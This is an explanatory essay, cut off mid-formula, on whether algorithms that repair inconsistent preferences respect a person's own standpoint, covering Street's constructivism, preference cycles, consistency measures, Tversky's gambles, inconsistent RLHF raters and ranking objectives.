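# Repairing inconsistent preferences by algorithm: does the result follow from the person's own standpoint?

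## What would it mean to correct a person's preferences by their own lights?

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a judgement that ranks one option against another. A person's preferences can conflict. Someone choosing among three jobs may prefer job A to job B for the pay, B to C for the short commute, and C to A for the hours. No ranking of the three jobs agrees with all of those preferences. Some algorithms take such a set and return a consistent ranking, using only the person's own answers and a rule for removing the conflict, without any outside view about which job is best.

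People who advise others, or build something that acts for them, would like to correct mistaken preferences without substituting their own values. Coherence-based correction, which changes a person's attitudes only by removing conflicts among them, seems to offer a way to do that. Whether it succeeds depends on where a person's reasons come from. On one theory, coherence among a person's attitudes almost entirely determines what reasons they have.

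### Reasons from within a standpoint

The theory is Humean constructivism, chiefly the work of the philosopher Sharon Street, who set it out in a 2008 article, *Constructivism about Reasons*, and again in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010). It starts from the practical standpoint, which is the whole set of a person's judgements about what is worth doing, having or avoiding, seen from the inside. A person has a reason to do something when the judgement that they have that reason follows from this standpoint together with the ordinary facts. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) takes as its starting point Street's wording that a claim about reasons is true when it is "entailed from within the practical point of view". The blog Philosophy Etc (2009) says more loosely that our reasons are the ones we would take ourselves to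 have after making our present judgements coherent, which is very nearly what a repair algorithm is meant to do.

Street's constructivism is "Humean" because it treats a person's starting values as contingent. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that everyone who reasons about what to do must value humanity, whatever else they value. Street denies that reasoning commits everyone to any particular value. She accepts the uncomfortable result that an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun would have reason to torture them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* uses this example, and many philosophers treat the result as an objection to the theory. It also shows how strict coherence-based correction has to be. A corrector who finds no conflict in Caligula's attitudes must leave them alone, and one who talks him out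 of torture anyway has brought in a value from outside them.

Street argues that even if people's judgements create their reasons, people can still be wrong about what to do, because their judgements set standards they can fail to meet. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) retells Street's example of two simple organisms, one valuing only its survival and the other only its death. Suppose each finds a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. The first has reason to leave the plant alone, so eating it would be a mistake, while the second has reason to eat it. Neither is wrong to value what it values, because neither has another value to check that one against.

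Some mistakes come from getting the facts wrong. A person with several values can also hold one that is mistaken by the standards of the others. Street imagines Alex, a smoker who has planned projects for his seventies and will need good health to finish them. Alex may be giving his future health less weight than his other judgements call for, and so underestimating how much it matters to him.

According to Street, these standards come from what judging is. Someone with no children is not a parent. In the same way, someone has not made a judgement if they claim conclusive reason to do a thing (reason enough to settle the question) while claiming, in full awareness, to have no reason at all to take the only means to it. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, finds further rules of this sort in Street's 2008 article. Nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that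 a fact is and is not a reason for an act. Nor can anyone hold that only one kind of fact counts as a reason while counting a fact of another kind.

### The plane and the chili

Two of Street's cases show these standards at work, and they work quite differently.

In the Rome case, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. A plane is the only way to do it, and she does not know this. Street concludes that she has a reason to board a plane, and has it by her own lights. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, breaks the argument into four steps:

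1. If she knew that the plane was the only means, and attended to the matter, she would judge that she had a reason to take it.
2. Since the plane is in fact the only means, then by her own lights she has a reason to take it, aware of it or not.
3. So the judgement "I have a reason to take a plane" withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. So she has a reason to take a plane.

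The handout's objection is to the last step. Suppose she had judged instead that her brother must get to Rome. By her lights he would have a reason to fly, but it would not follow that he actually had one. Moving from "her standpoint implies it" to "it is so" requires a further assumption, constructivism. A repair algorithm that only tracks what a person is committed to can stop a step earlier, at the claim about what her standpoint implies. The last step matters if we also want to claim that she ought to act on the result.

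In the chili case, Beth (the handout's name for her) judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. A stronger form of the Rome reasoning holds that conclusive reason for an end gives conclusive reason for any necessary means. Leaving the chili is necessary for a long life, so on her second judgement Beth has conclusive reason to leave it, which contradicts her first judgement that she has conclusive reason to eat it.

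Street avoids this problem by adding a condition. A judgement yields a conclusive reason only if acting on it does not conflict with something the person more deeply judges they have reason to do. Depth depends on how strongly the person holds a judgement and how central it is to their whole web of judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that Beth's wish for a long life supports, and is supported by, many other things she cares about. Her judgement about lunch has few such connections, so it does not give her a conclusive reason.

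In the Rome case, the facts and one judgement yield another judgement. No judgement has to be dropped, and any two people who worked it out would get the same answer. In the chili case, the facts and two judgements yield a contradiction, and neither logic nor the facts about peanuts determine which judgement to drop. In Street's theory, the ranking by depth determines this. An algorithm likewise needs a repair rule, which determines which of several conflicting attitudes to drop.

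The Rome case is simple only if nothing in the woman's standpoint counts against flying. In the final version of the theory, as Berker (2014) states it in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, the depth condition applies to necessary means as well as to ends. If the woman were deeply convinced that nobody should fly, her case would be the same kind as Beth's.

Schwartz and Velasco offer a formal definition of "follows from" that shows why a conflict must be resolved first. A set of beliefs and plans entails a further plan if the person carries out that plan in every possible world where all the beliefs are true and all the plans succeed. Their example is Street's Ann, who cares above all about counting blades of grass and needs a calculator to do it. Her set entails buying a calculator, because she buys one in every world where she counts her grass. But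 once Beth has been told about the peanuts, there is no possible world in which her beliefs are true and she both eats the chili and lives to old age. Any claim about every world in an empty collection is true, so Beth's set entails every plan, including eating the chili, not eating it, and buying a calculator.

Schwartz and Velasco also describe a looser version, in which a ranking function orders a list of options based on the person's attitudes. That could give a sensible verdict for Beth, but somebody has to choose the function. *Applications in Metaethics* makes a similar complaint about Street's depth condition, arguing that once the theory weighs judgements against each other, talk of what a standpoint "entails" becomes "awkward and misleading".

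### Comparisons, cycles and repairs

Most of the algorithms in question work on thinner material than Beth's web of values. Their unit is the comparison, a single judgement that one option is better than another, written A ≻ B for "A is better than B". They check sets of comparisons against axioms, which are general rules of consistent choice. Two axioms matter most here:

- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
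- Completeness: for any two options, the person judges one better than the other or judges them equally good.

A cycle is a set of comparisons that runs in a circle, as with the three jobs, where A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. A repair is any change that makes the remaining set consistent, whether by altering, dropping or reweighting some attitudes. Philosophers have long called the state that such changes aim at "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches it by adjusting particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit.

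Street's two cases have close counterparts among comparisons. Someone who holds A ≻ B and B ≻ C and has never thought about A against C is in the position of the traveller to Rome. Transitivity adds A ≻ C, and nothing has to go. Someone with a full cycle is in Beth's position. Reversing any one of the three comparisons cures it, and each choice gives a different ranking:

| Comparison reversed | Resulting ranking | Top option |
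|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C | A |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A | B |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B | C |

Each ranking keeps two of the three original comparisons, so we can't choose among them by changing as little as possible. Dropping a comparison instead of reversing it is not a smaller change. If C ≻ A is dropped, the other two comparisons imply A ≻ C by transitivity.

Beth's judgements come with a great deal of surrounding material, which Street's depth condition uses. For the job-seeker we have only three comparisons, which don't show how strongly the person holds each one or what else depends on it. An algorithm that receives only comparisons therefore could not apply Street's rule, even if its designer wanted it to.

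Completeness raises a difficulty that neither of Street's cases covers. Suppose someone judges A better than B and A better than C, but has no view on how B compares with C. These judgments don't conflict, and they imply nothing about how to rank B and C. An algorithm that must return a full ranking will still place one above the other or call them equal.

### Discovering a commitment or supplying one

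A repair may reveal what the person was already committed to, as when a travel agent points out that only a plane will get them there in time. It may instead add a commitment the person lacked. This second kind of repair can still be useful, but it is a proposal, and the person can reject it without making a mistake.

Sankaran stresses that, on Street's theory, people can have commitments they know nothing about. In Sankaran's example, someone who has a reason to drink water also has a reason to drink H2O, even if they have never heard the formula and would deny having that reason. So a person's surprise at a repaired ranking, or even their protest, does not show that the repair was imposed on them.

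One way to tell the readings apart is to ask what a repaired ranking depends on. It depends on the attitudes that go in, on the standard of consistency that marks some of them as conflicting, and on the repair rule. Hold the person fixed and vary any of these. If the ranking changes, and nothing in the person's standpoint favours one setting over the other, then part of the result came from whoever chose the setting. The discovery reading therefore has three requirements:

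1. The inputs must be the person's own attitudes.
2. The consistency standard must be one the person is bound by.
3. The choice of what gives way must come from the person.

Asking people questions does not guarantee the right inputs, because an answer does not always express an attitude the person holds, and attitudes differ in what they commit a person to. Street separates judgements about reasons from desires, by which she means something like passing conscious whims, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) explains. In her example, a man will die unless surgeons amputate his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg without error. But if he values his life, he cannot consistently judge that he has no reason to have the operation. An algorithm that treated his two wants as judgements would find a conflict to repair where, on Street's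 account, he had made no mistake.

The consistency standard is a harder case. Street's standards are supposed to bind everyone who makes judgements at all, and transitivity is not obviously among them. No two comparisons in a cycle contradict each other; they conflict only if transitivity is assumed. Greif proposes testing whether a rule is part of valuing as such by asking whether a competent user of the word would say that someone who breaks the rule has stopped valuing. The job-seeker with circular preferences still seems to be preferring things. If transitivity binds them, it is probably for another reason, perhaps because they accept it as a rule for their own choices. Some philosophers also doubt that harmony is always called for. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire,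 is sometimes appropriate.

Sankaran raises a more general worry about what determines whether one judgement follows from another. If a fact independent of the person determines this, then part of what binds them comes from outside their standpoint. If the person alone determines it, then whatever they accept as following does follow, and they can never be wrong about it. Sankaran proposes that the deliberation of the person's community determines what their judgements commit them to. The person can then be wrong, but the standard for correcting them depends partly on other people's practice, not only on their own lights.

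Street's account of what should give way in a conflict goes beyond the depth condition. Philosophical Disquisitions lists three ways she allows for handling a conflict between values. The person may already have a judgement, often an implicit one, about how to trade the two values off. One judgement may be more fundamental than the other. Or the conflict may be a real dilemma that stays unresolved, though Street thinks people should be slow to conclude this, since many supposed dilemmas come from missing information. An algorithm that always returns a ranking excludes this third possibility from the start.

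Even the depth condition may not come from the person's own standpoint. Greif imagines Joe, who cares more about his long-term health than about smoking but starts from the smoking and reasons that, since he wants to smoke, he need not live so long. Joe may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing, so the rule "start from the stronger value" is not part of what valuing is. Greif adds that the rule gives no answer when one strong value conflicts with several weaker ones, as when a closeted lesbian's sexuality conflicts with her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection. The concept of valuing doesn't determine how to add those up. Depth also doesn't help when two conflicting judgements are equally shallow, a case that a later section discusses.

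Street's defence is that the question concerns this person's reasons, and that a person is, in an important sense, to be identified with their strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* replies that this identification is itself a substantive claim, which someone could reject and still value things. The reply looks right. Although how strongly Beth holds each judgement is a fact about her, a modeller can apply the rule that the stronger and more central judgement should prevail without her ever having accepted it. This matters a great deal for Street's view because, on Greif's reading, she grants that if a person's reasons varied with an arbitrary order of considering their judgements, there would be no fact about what those reasons were.

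Leaving the choice to the person has its own difficulty, because we may be unable to tell whether his choice changed his values. Suppose somebody shows Alex that his projects and his health count decisively against smoking, and he says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. Greif asks whether Alex has breached his values or changed them, and finds no way to distinguish the two in Street's theory. The same doubt arises if Alex quits. He may have discovered what he was already committed to, or he may have decided only then, and an observer couldn't tell which.

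## When do conflicting answers show that a person's preferences conflict?

A repair algorithm works on a person's answers to questions, which can conflict even when their preferences do not. Someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Friday may have misread one of the questions, may not care which they drink, or may prefer coffee on Fridays. Only some such explanations leave anything to repair. Researchers have several tests for conflicting answers, but most reveal little about the cause.

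### Measuring inconsistency

The simplest test is to ask the same question twice. Researchers can also word it in two ways that mean the same thing, such as saying that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. Finding a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, takes at least three comparisons. With three options and no ties, a person can answer those comparisons in eight ways. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that fit a ranking. The other two are cycles, so someone who answered each comparison by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

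Many studies count cyclic triples and treat the total as a measure of how inconsistent a person or group is. But the total can vary widely between people who are each one reversed answer away from a perfect ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example in which a person choosing among options numbered 0 to 101 always prefers the larger number, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, their answers contain one cycle. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, their answers contain 100 cycles, because each option in between completes one.

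The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used method for decisions with several criteria, has a more elaborate measure. Thomas Saaty, who introduced the method in the 1970s, had people say how many times better one option is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then consistency requires A to be six times as good as C. The answers for n options fill a square table. The table's largest eigenvalue, λmax, equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Two formulas turn this into a score:

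- Consistency index: CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)
- Consistency ratio: CR = CI / RI

RI, the random index, is the average CI of tables filled in at random from the same scale. It is 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four and 1.49 for ten. Under Saaty's rule, a table is acceptable if its CR is at most 0.1. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that the inconsistency of such a table is at most a tenth of the average for random tables.

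*Are inconsistent decision better?*, by Ishizaka and Antoniades, introduces the method with an example in which someone likes one fruit twice as much as a second, and the second three times as much as a third. These answers imply that the person likes the first fruit six times as much as the third, but the person's direct answer is only twice as much. For three options, λmax is 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of the direct answer divided by the implied one. With t equal to the cube root of 2/6, λmax is about 3.14 and CR is about 0.12, so the table fails the consistency test. But the answers contain no cycle, since the person ranks the fruits in the same order throughout.

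Preferences can form a cycle even when the consistency ratio (CR) is low. Somebody who finds A 1.1 times as good as B, B 1.1 times as good as C, and C 1.1 times as good as A has a complete cycle and a CR below 0.01. The scale can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. A person who finds A six times as good as B and B six times as good as C would need to answer "36" for A against C, but the highest answer available is 9, which gives a CR of 0.19. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that, with four options, only 343 of the 24,137,569 tables the scale allows are perfectly consistent.

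Obata and Shiraishi also point out that the 0.1 threshold "had no theoretical basis". Saaty first applied it to CI and later to CR, and it is unclear whether 0.1 means the same degree of consistency for four options as for ten. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) likewise calls such thresholds arbitrary and lists critics going back to 1989, one of whom objected to equating inconsistency with randomness. That objection matters most here because a table can be far more orderly than random answers and still contain a direct contradiction, which a repair would have to resolve.

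### How consistent preferences can produce a cycle

Slips are the most obvious cause of conflicting answers. Suppose a person ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Their answers form a cycle if they slip only on A against C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) or on both of the other questions but not on A against C (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the chance of a cycle is 9%. Ten options contain 120 triples, so a person with a consistent ranking of ten options would produce about eleven such cycles on average.

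Slips cannot explain all conflicting answers, though. Regenwetter and colleagues mention a 1993 attempt to explain cycles as transitive preferences plus error, which fit the data only with error rates above 25%. At such rates, it is hard to say that the person has a ranking and keeps answering against it by mistake.

People may also give conflicting answers because they are forced to choose. Suppose someone can't say whether nursing or music would be the better career for them, and a slightly higher nursing salary wouldn't settle it. They do prefer the better-paid nursing job to the worse-paid one. If a survey makes them choose between nursing and music, they may guess at random. A quarter of the time, they will then pick music over the better-paid nursing job and the worse-paid nursing job over music. Together with their preference for better pay, those two guesses make a cycle. Benavoli,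 Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove more generally that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose at random and so sometimes reverse herself.

Allowing ties helps only partly, because "equal" does not mean "I can't compare these". In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could answer "equally important". About 60% had no violations of transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%. But if the career-chooser marks both nursing jobs as equal to music, transitivity requires the two jobs to be equal to each other. They aren't, so the study's scoring would count a violation.

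A cycle can also appear when researchers pool the answers of several people. Take three people with these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In a group of three, persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preference therefore runs in a circle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Nobody in the group has made a mistake, so an algorithm that "repairs" the cycle is choosing whose preferences to override.

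The pooled answers may not contain the information needed to separate the preferences behind them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result that two-way comparisons from a mixed group cannot identify what the different types of people in it prefer. To identify those preferences, researchers need each person to rank three or more options.

The same thing can happen within one person. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the nearer one, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These totals form a cycle, which makes the student doubt her rationality,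 but her choices on any one day follow a ranking.

### The dispute over Tversky's gamblers

The advisor example illustrates a famous experiment from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which was designed to produce preference cycles that were not the result of chance. Tversky used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and gamble e an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step from a to e lowered the payoff by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Participants saw the chances only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the payoff and between distant ones by the chance of winning. Someone who follows that rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

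Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices in a preliminary session fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten comparisons 20 times. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight violated it, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time.

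Tversky picked his participants for this pattern, so the experiment could not show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it did. Regenwetter and colleagues make two objections to the claim that it showed any cycles at all. The first is statistical and rests on a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which used the correct distribution for the test and found only one of Tversky's violations to be significant. Few people noticed the reanalysis. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of it in the previous 20 years, compared with more than 600 for Tversky.

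The other objection applies even to a significant violation. Weak stochastic transitivity concerns totals over many occasions, and the advisor violates it while having a ranking every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test something else, namely whether the choices could have come from a person who has some ranking on every occasion, though perhaps not always the same one. If such a person prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, the person prefers A to C. In general:

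P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

This condition is called the triangle inequality, and the advisor satisfies it. A second advisor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time would pass Tversky's test, because the majority choices form a consistent ranking, but would violate the triangle inequality.

Tversky's first participant fails both. This person chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so they should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but they did so only 15% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, though, some people will fall below the limit by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and found violations no more often than a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. Of 107 datasets pooled across participants, 12 fell outside the limits,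 four of them significantly.

That result is weaker evidence for transitivity than it may seem. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the exact reverse on the others, chooses each option in a pair half the time. Their choices satisfy the triangle inequality even though they never have a ranking. The test can therefore show only that choices are compatible with transitive preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticised the model's assumption that a person draws a preference afresh for every choice. Another approach treats answers as true preferences disturbed by errors.

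Later evidence is mixed. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals who predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity, though the advisor's case shows why such violations alone don't settle whether a person's preferences conflict. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, used gambles arranged in a circle so that each will probably pay more than the next. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* quotes their stronger conclusion that the resulting cycles reflect intransitive preferences and not noise.

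There is also evidence that preferences can be unstable without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle inequality to the choices of people with damage to part of the brain's frontal lobe. As the title indicates, these people changed their choices from one occasion to another, but their preferences stayed transitive.

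Perhaps the best evidence that Tversky found truly intransitive preferences is an interview. One participant told him that the difference between neighbouring gambles was small, "so I would pick the one with the higher payoff", while for distant gambles he went by probability. A person who follows that rule has cyclic preferences even if his mood and circumstances stay the same. This is one man's account, given after the fact, but it fits his choices well. We know that the advisor's preferences are transitive because we know how she chooses, and this man's account of how he chose gives us reason to think that his were not.

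### Raters who contradict themselves

Companies that train language models collect human judgements on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters score or compare a model's replies, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that describing preferences by such scores assumes they are complete and transitive. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so fitting a reward model removes any cycle in the data, whatever caused it.

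Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should first ask whether the answers express preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion to report, and their answers are called non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations are salient at the time. These constructed preferences can change with the wording of the question.

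Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated replies during conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language-processing model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within a person.

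By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since it was 54.9% in a robustness check that used 43,933 pairs.

The PluriHarms rate is probably too high. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and by the researchers' analysis only three of the pairs are equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt to be worse, so it should get a higher score. In about 106 of the observations, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, but the definition still counts these as inconsistent. Leaving them out of the 240 inconsistent observations lowers the rate to about 20%.

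The three equivalent pairs give cleaner evidence. In these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same thing.

For causes, the researchers turned to 44 cases in PRISM where a person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types and proposed a way of handling each:

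| Type | Cause of the inconsistency | Cases | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view | 25 (57%) | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a view from what is salient | 14 (32%) | Ask better questions, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen raters |
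| Genuine preference | The rater has a real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called that a constructed preference, because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Someone who gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt had probably not read it properly the first time.

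This sorting relies on the researchers' judgement about whether anybody could have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of those on subjective or value-laden content. The strong link between content and type, which they take as support for their scheme, is weak evidence because content was one of the things they used to assign the types. The PRISM raters were judging replies within whole conversations, so someone who gave a greeting 10 points may have been annoyed by something else in the conversation.

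Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks that rely less on judgement. Answers that change when researchers ask again later suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. Answers that change with the order of the options suggest that the rater is cutting corners. Researchers can also compare answers to different questions about the same value, where conflicts could mean that the rater has either no view or an unsettled one.

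None of the checks will catch a person who consistently reads the question differently from everyone else. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. Pooling their answers can then produce a conflict that neither rater has.

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The detailed results support a weaker claim. The 13.2 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that. An appendix describes a simulation of the majority verdicts that drew five raters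 at a time. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix does not explain how these numbers give 18.6%.

The measure of inconsistency behind these results also differs from the 15-point rule. It divides the spread of a person's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread expected for a random selection of that person's scores. A rater who finds some prompts about self-harm dangerous and others harmless therefore gets a high inconsistency value. So the finding that "inconsistent" raters are more permissive may partly mean that people who draw distinctions within a theme are more permissive. If so, excluding them would remove their point of view from the data along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave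 open whether filtering improves reward models.

### Which conflicts call for a repair

If one answer was a slip, the person can usually identify it when asked again. If they took "better job" to mean better paid in one question and more enjoyable in the next, both answers can stand and the question needs rewording. If a cycle appears only when answers are combined across people or occasions, separating the answers again removes it, and changing anyone's ranking would introduce an error. If a person cannot compare two options, an accurate record leaves that comparison blank. An algorithm that fills in the blank adds a commitment the person hasn't made, and one that treats a forced guess as a judgement may overturn a real preference because of it.

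A similar danger arises with non-attitudes, which are answers that express no view. Deleting one does the person no harm, but the algorithm has to delete the right answer. Suppose a cycle contains two firm judgements and one answer given at random. Nobody can identify the random answer from the three comparisons alone. Asking all three questions again on another day would often reveal it, because the firm judgements would stay the same.

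Constructed preferences are harder to deal with because they contain some information about what the person cares about. The rater who gave the Kanye reply 87 and 54 may value both balance and directness, in which case neither score is a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning from, but they object to learning from differences that come from wording or order. To tell weak preferences from these differences, researchers have to vary the wording and order on purpose, which they rarely do when collecting data to train reward models.

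Some cycles survive all this, such as those produced by a rule like the gambler's. In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants. When shown his own cycles, one student said he must have made a mistake somewhere. When Tversky explained the rule that would produce them, the student answered that it was "a reasonable way to make choices" and that he had probably used it before. Reversing one of his comparisons would make his answers about those applicants transitive, but he would still have the rule, and it could produce another cycle with the next group.

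## How do algorithms remove a cycle, and do they agree?

If a person's cycle remains after every check for slips, misread questions and pooled answers, an algorithm that must return a ranking has to overrule at least one of their answers. Designers usually write the repair rule as an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate ranking. The algorithm returns the ranking with the best score, and different objective functions can lead to different rankings from the same answers.

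Take someone with three job offers. Job A is near their ageing parents, job B pays more, and job C leaves their evenings free. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When an adviser asks how strong each preference is, they answer 6, 3 and 2 out of 10. Six rankings are possible:

| Ranking | Comparisons reversed | Number reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C ≻ A | 1 | 2 |
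| C, A, B | B ≻ C | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | B ≻ C and C ≻ A | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | A ≻ B | 1 | 6 |
| B, A, C | A ≻ B and C ≻ A | 2 | 8 |
| C, B, A | A ≻ B and B ≻ C | 2 | 9 |

### Counting reversals

The simplest objective is to reverse as few of the person's comparisons as possible. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. They draw an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats, then look for the smallest set of arrows whose reversal leaves no loop. Voting theorists use the same objective to combine many people's votes, and call the result a Kemeny ranking. For the three jobs, three rankings tie because each reverses only one comparison.

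Counting reversals makes sense if every answer is equally reliable. If a person with a true ranking gets one comparison in ten wrong, a cycle is nine times as likely to come from one slip as from two, so the ranking with the fewest reversals is the most probable one. But the job-seeker's answers probably aren't equally reliable, since they feel much more strongly about some than others.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend the count to choices from more than two options. Their swaps index looks at each choice and counts the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one. It then adds up these counts, weighting each by how often the choice occurs:

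cost of a ranking = Σ (frequency of the choice) × (number of available options ranked above the chosen one)

With pairs alone, each reversed comparison counts as one swap. Choices from larger sets add information. Suppose the job-seeker makes each comparison once, then looks at all three offers together and picks B. The ranking A, B, C now requires two swaps; C, A, B requires three; and B, C, A requires only one. This breaks the tie using the job-seeker's own choice rather than one made by the modeller.

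Apesteguia and Ballester prove that nearly every possible set of frequencies gives a single best ranking rather than a tie. Someone who answers each of three questions once is an exception, because the frequencies are all equal.

They also prove that the index recovers a person's true ranking under one main condition. For any two options, the person must choose the better one more often than the worse one across all the sets that contain both. This condition holds if choices reflect fixed values plus random errors, if people sometimes pick the wrong option by accident, or if choosing carefully takes effort. It can fail if people overlook good options. Lu (2023) extended the result to consumers who choose quantities of goods, and found that only some models of imperfect choice meet the condition needed there.

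This guarantee does not cover a persistent cycle. If someone chooses only from pairs, and usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, then every ranking contradicts at least one of these usual choices, so none meets the condition. The index still returns the nearest ranking, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it is the person's own.

Finding the ranking with the fewest reversals is also hard when there are many options. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

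### Reversing the least total strength

An obvious way to break the tie is to add up the strengths of the comparisons each ranking reverses. The ranking A, B, C then has the lowest total, 2, followed by C, A, B with 3. The swaps index gives the same ranking if the strengths are frequencies, meaning that the person chose A over B six times, B over C three times and C over A twice.

The argument from error rates supports this objective too, provided the strengths measure how reliable each answer is. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, and let its weight be the log-odds that it is right:

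w = ln((1 − p) / p)

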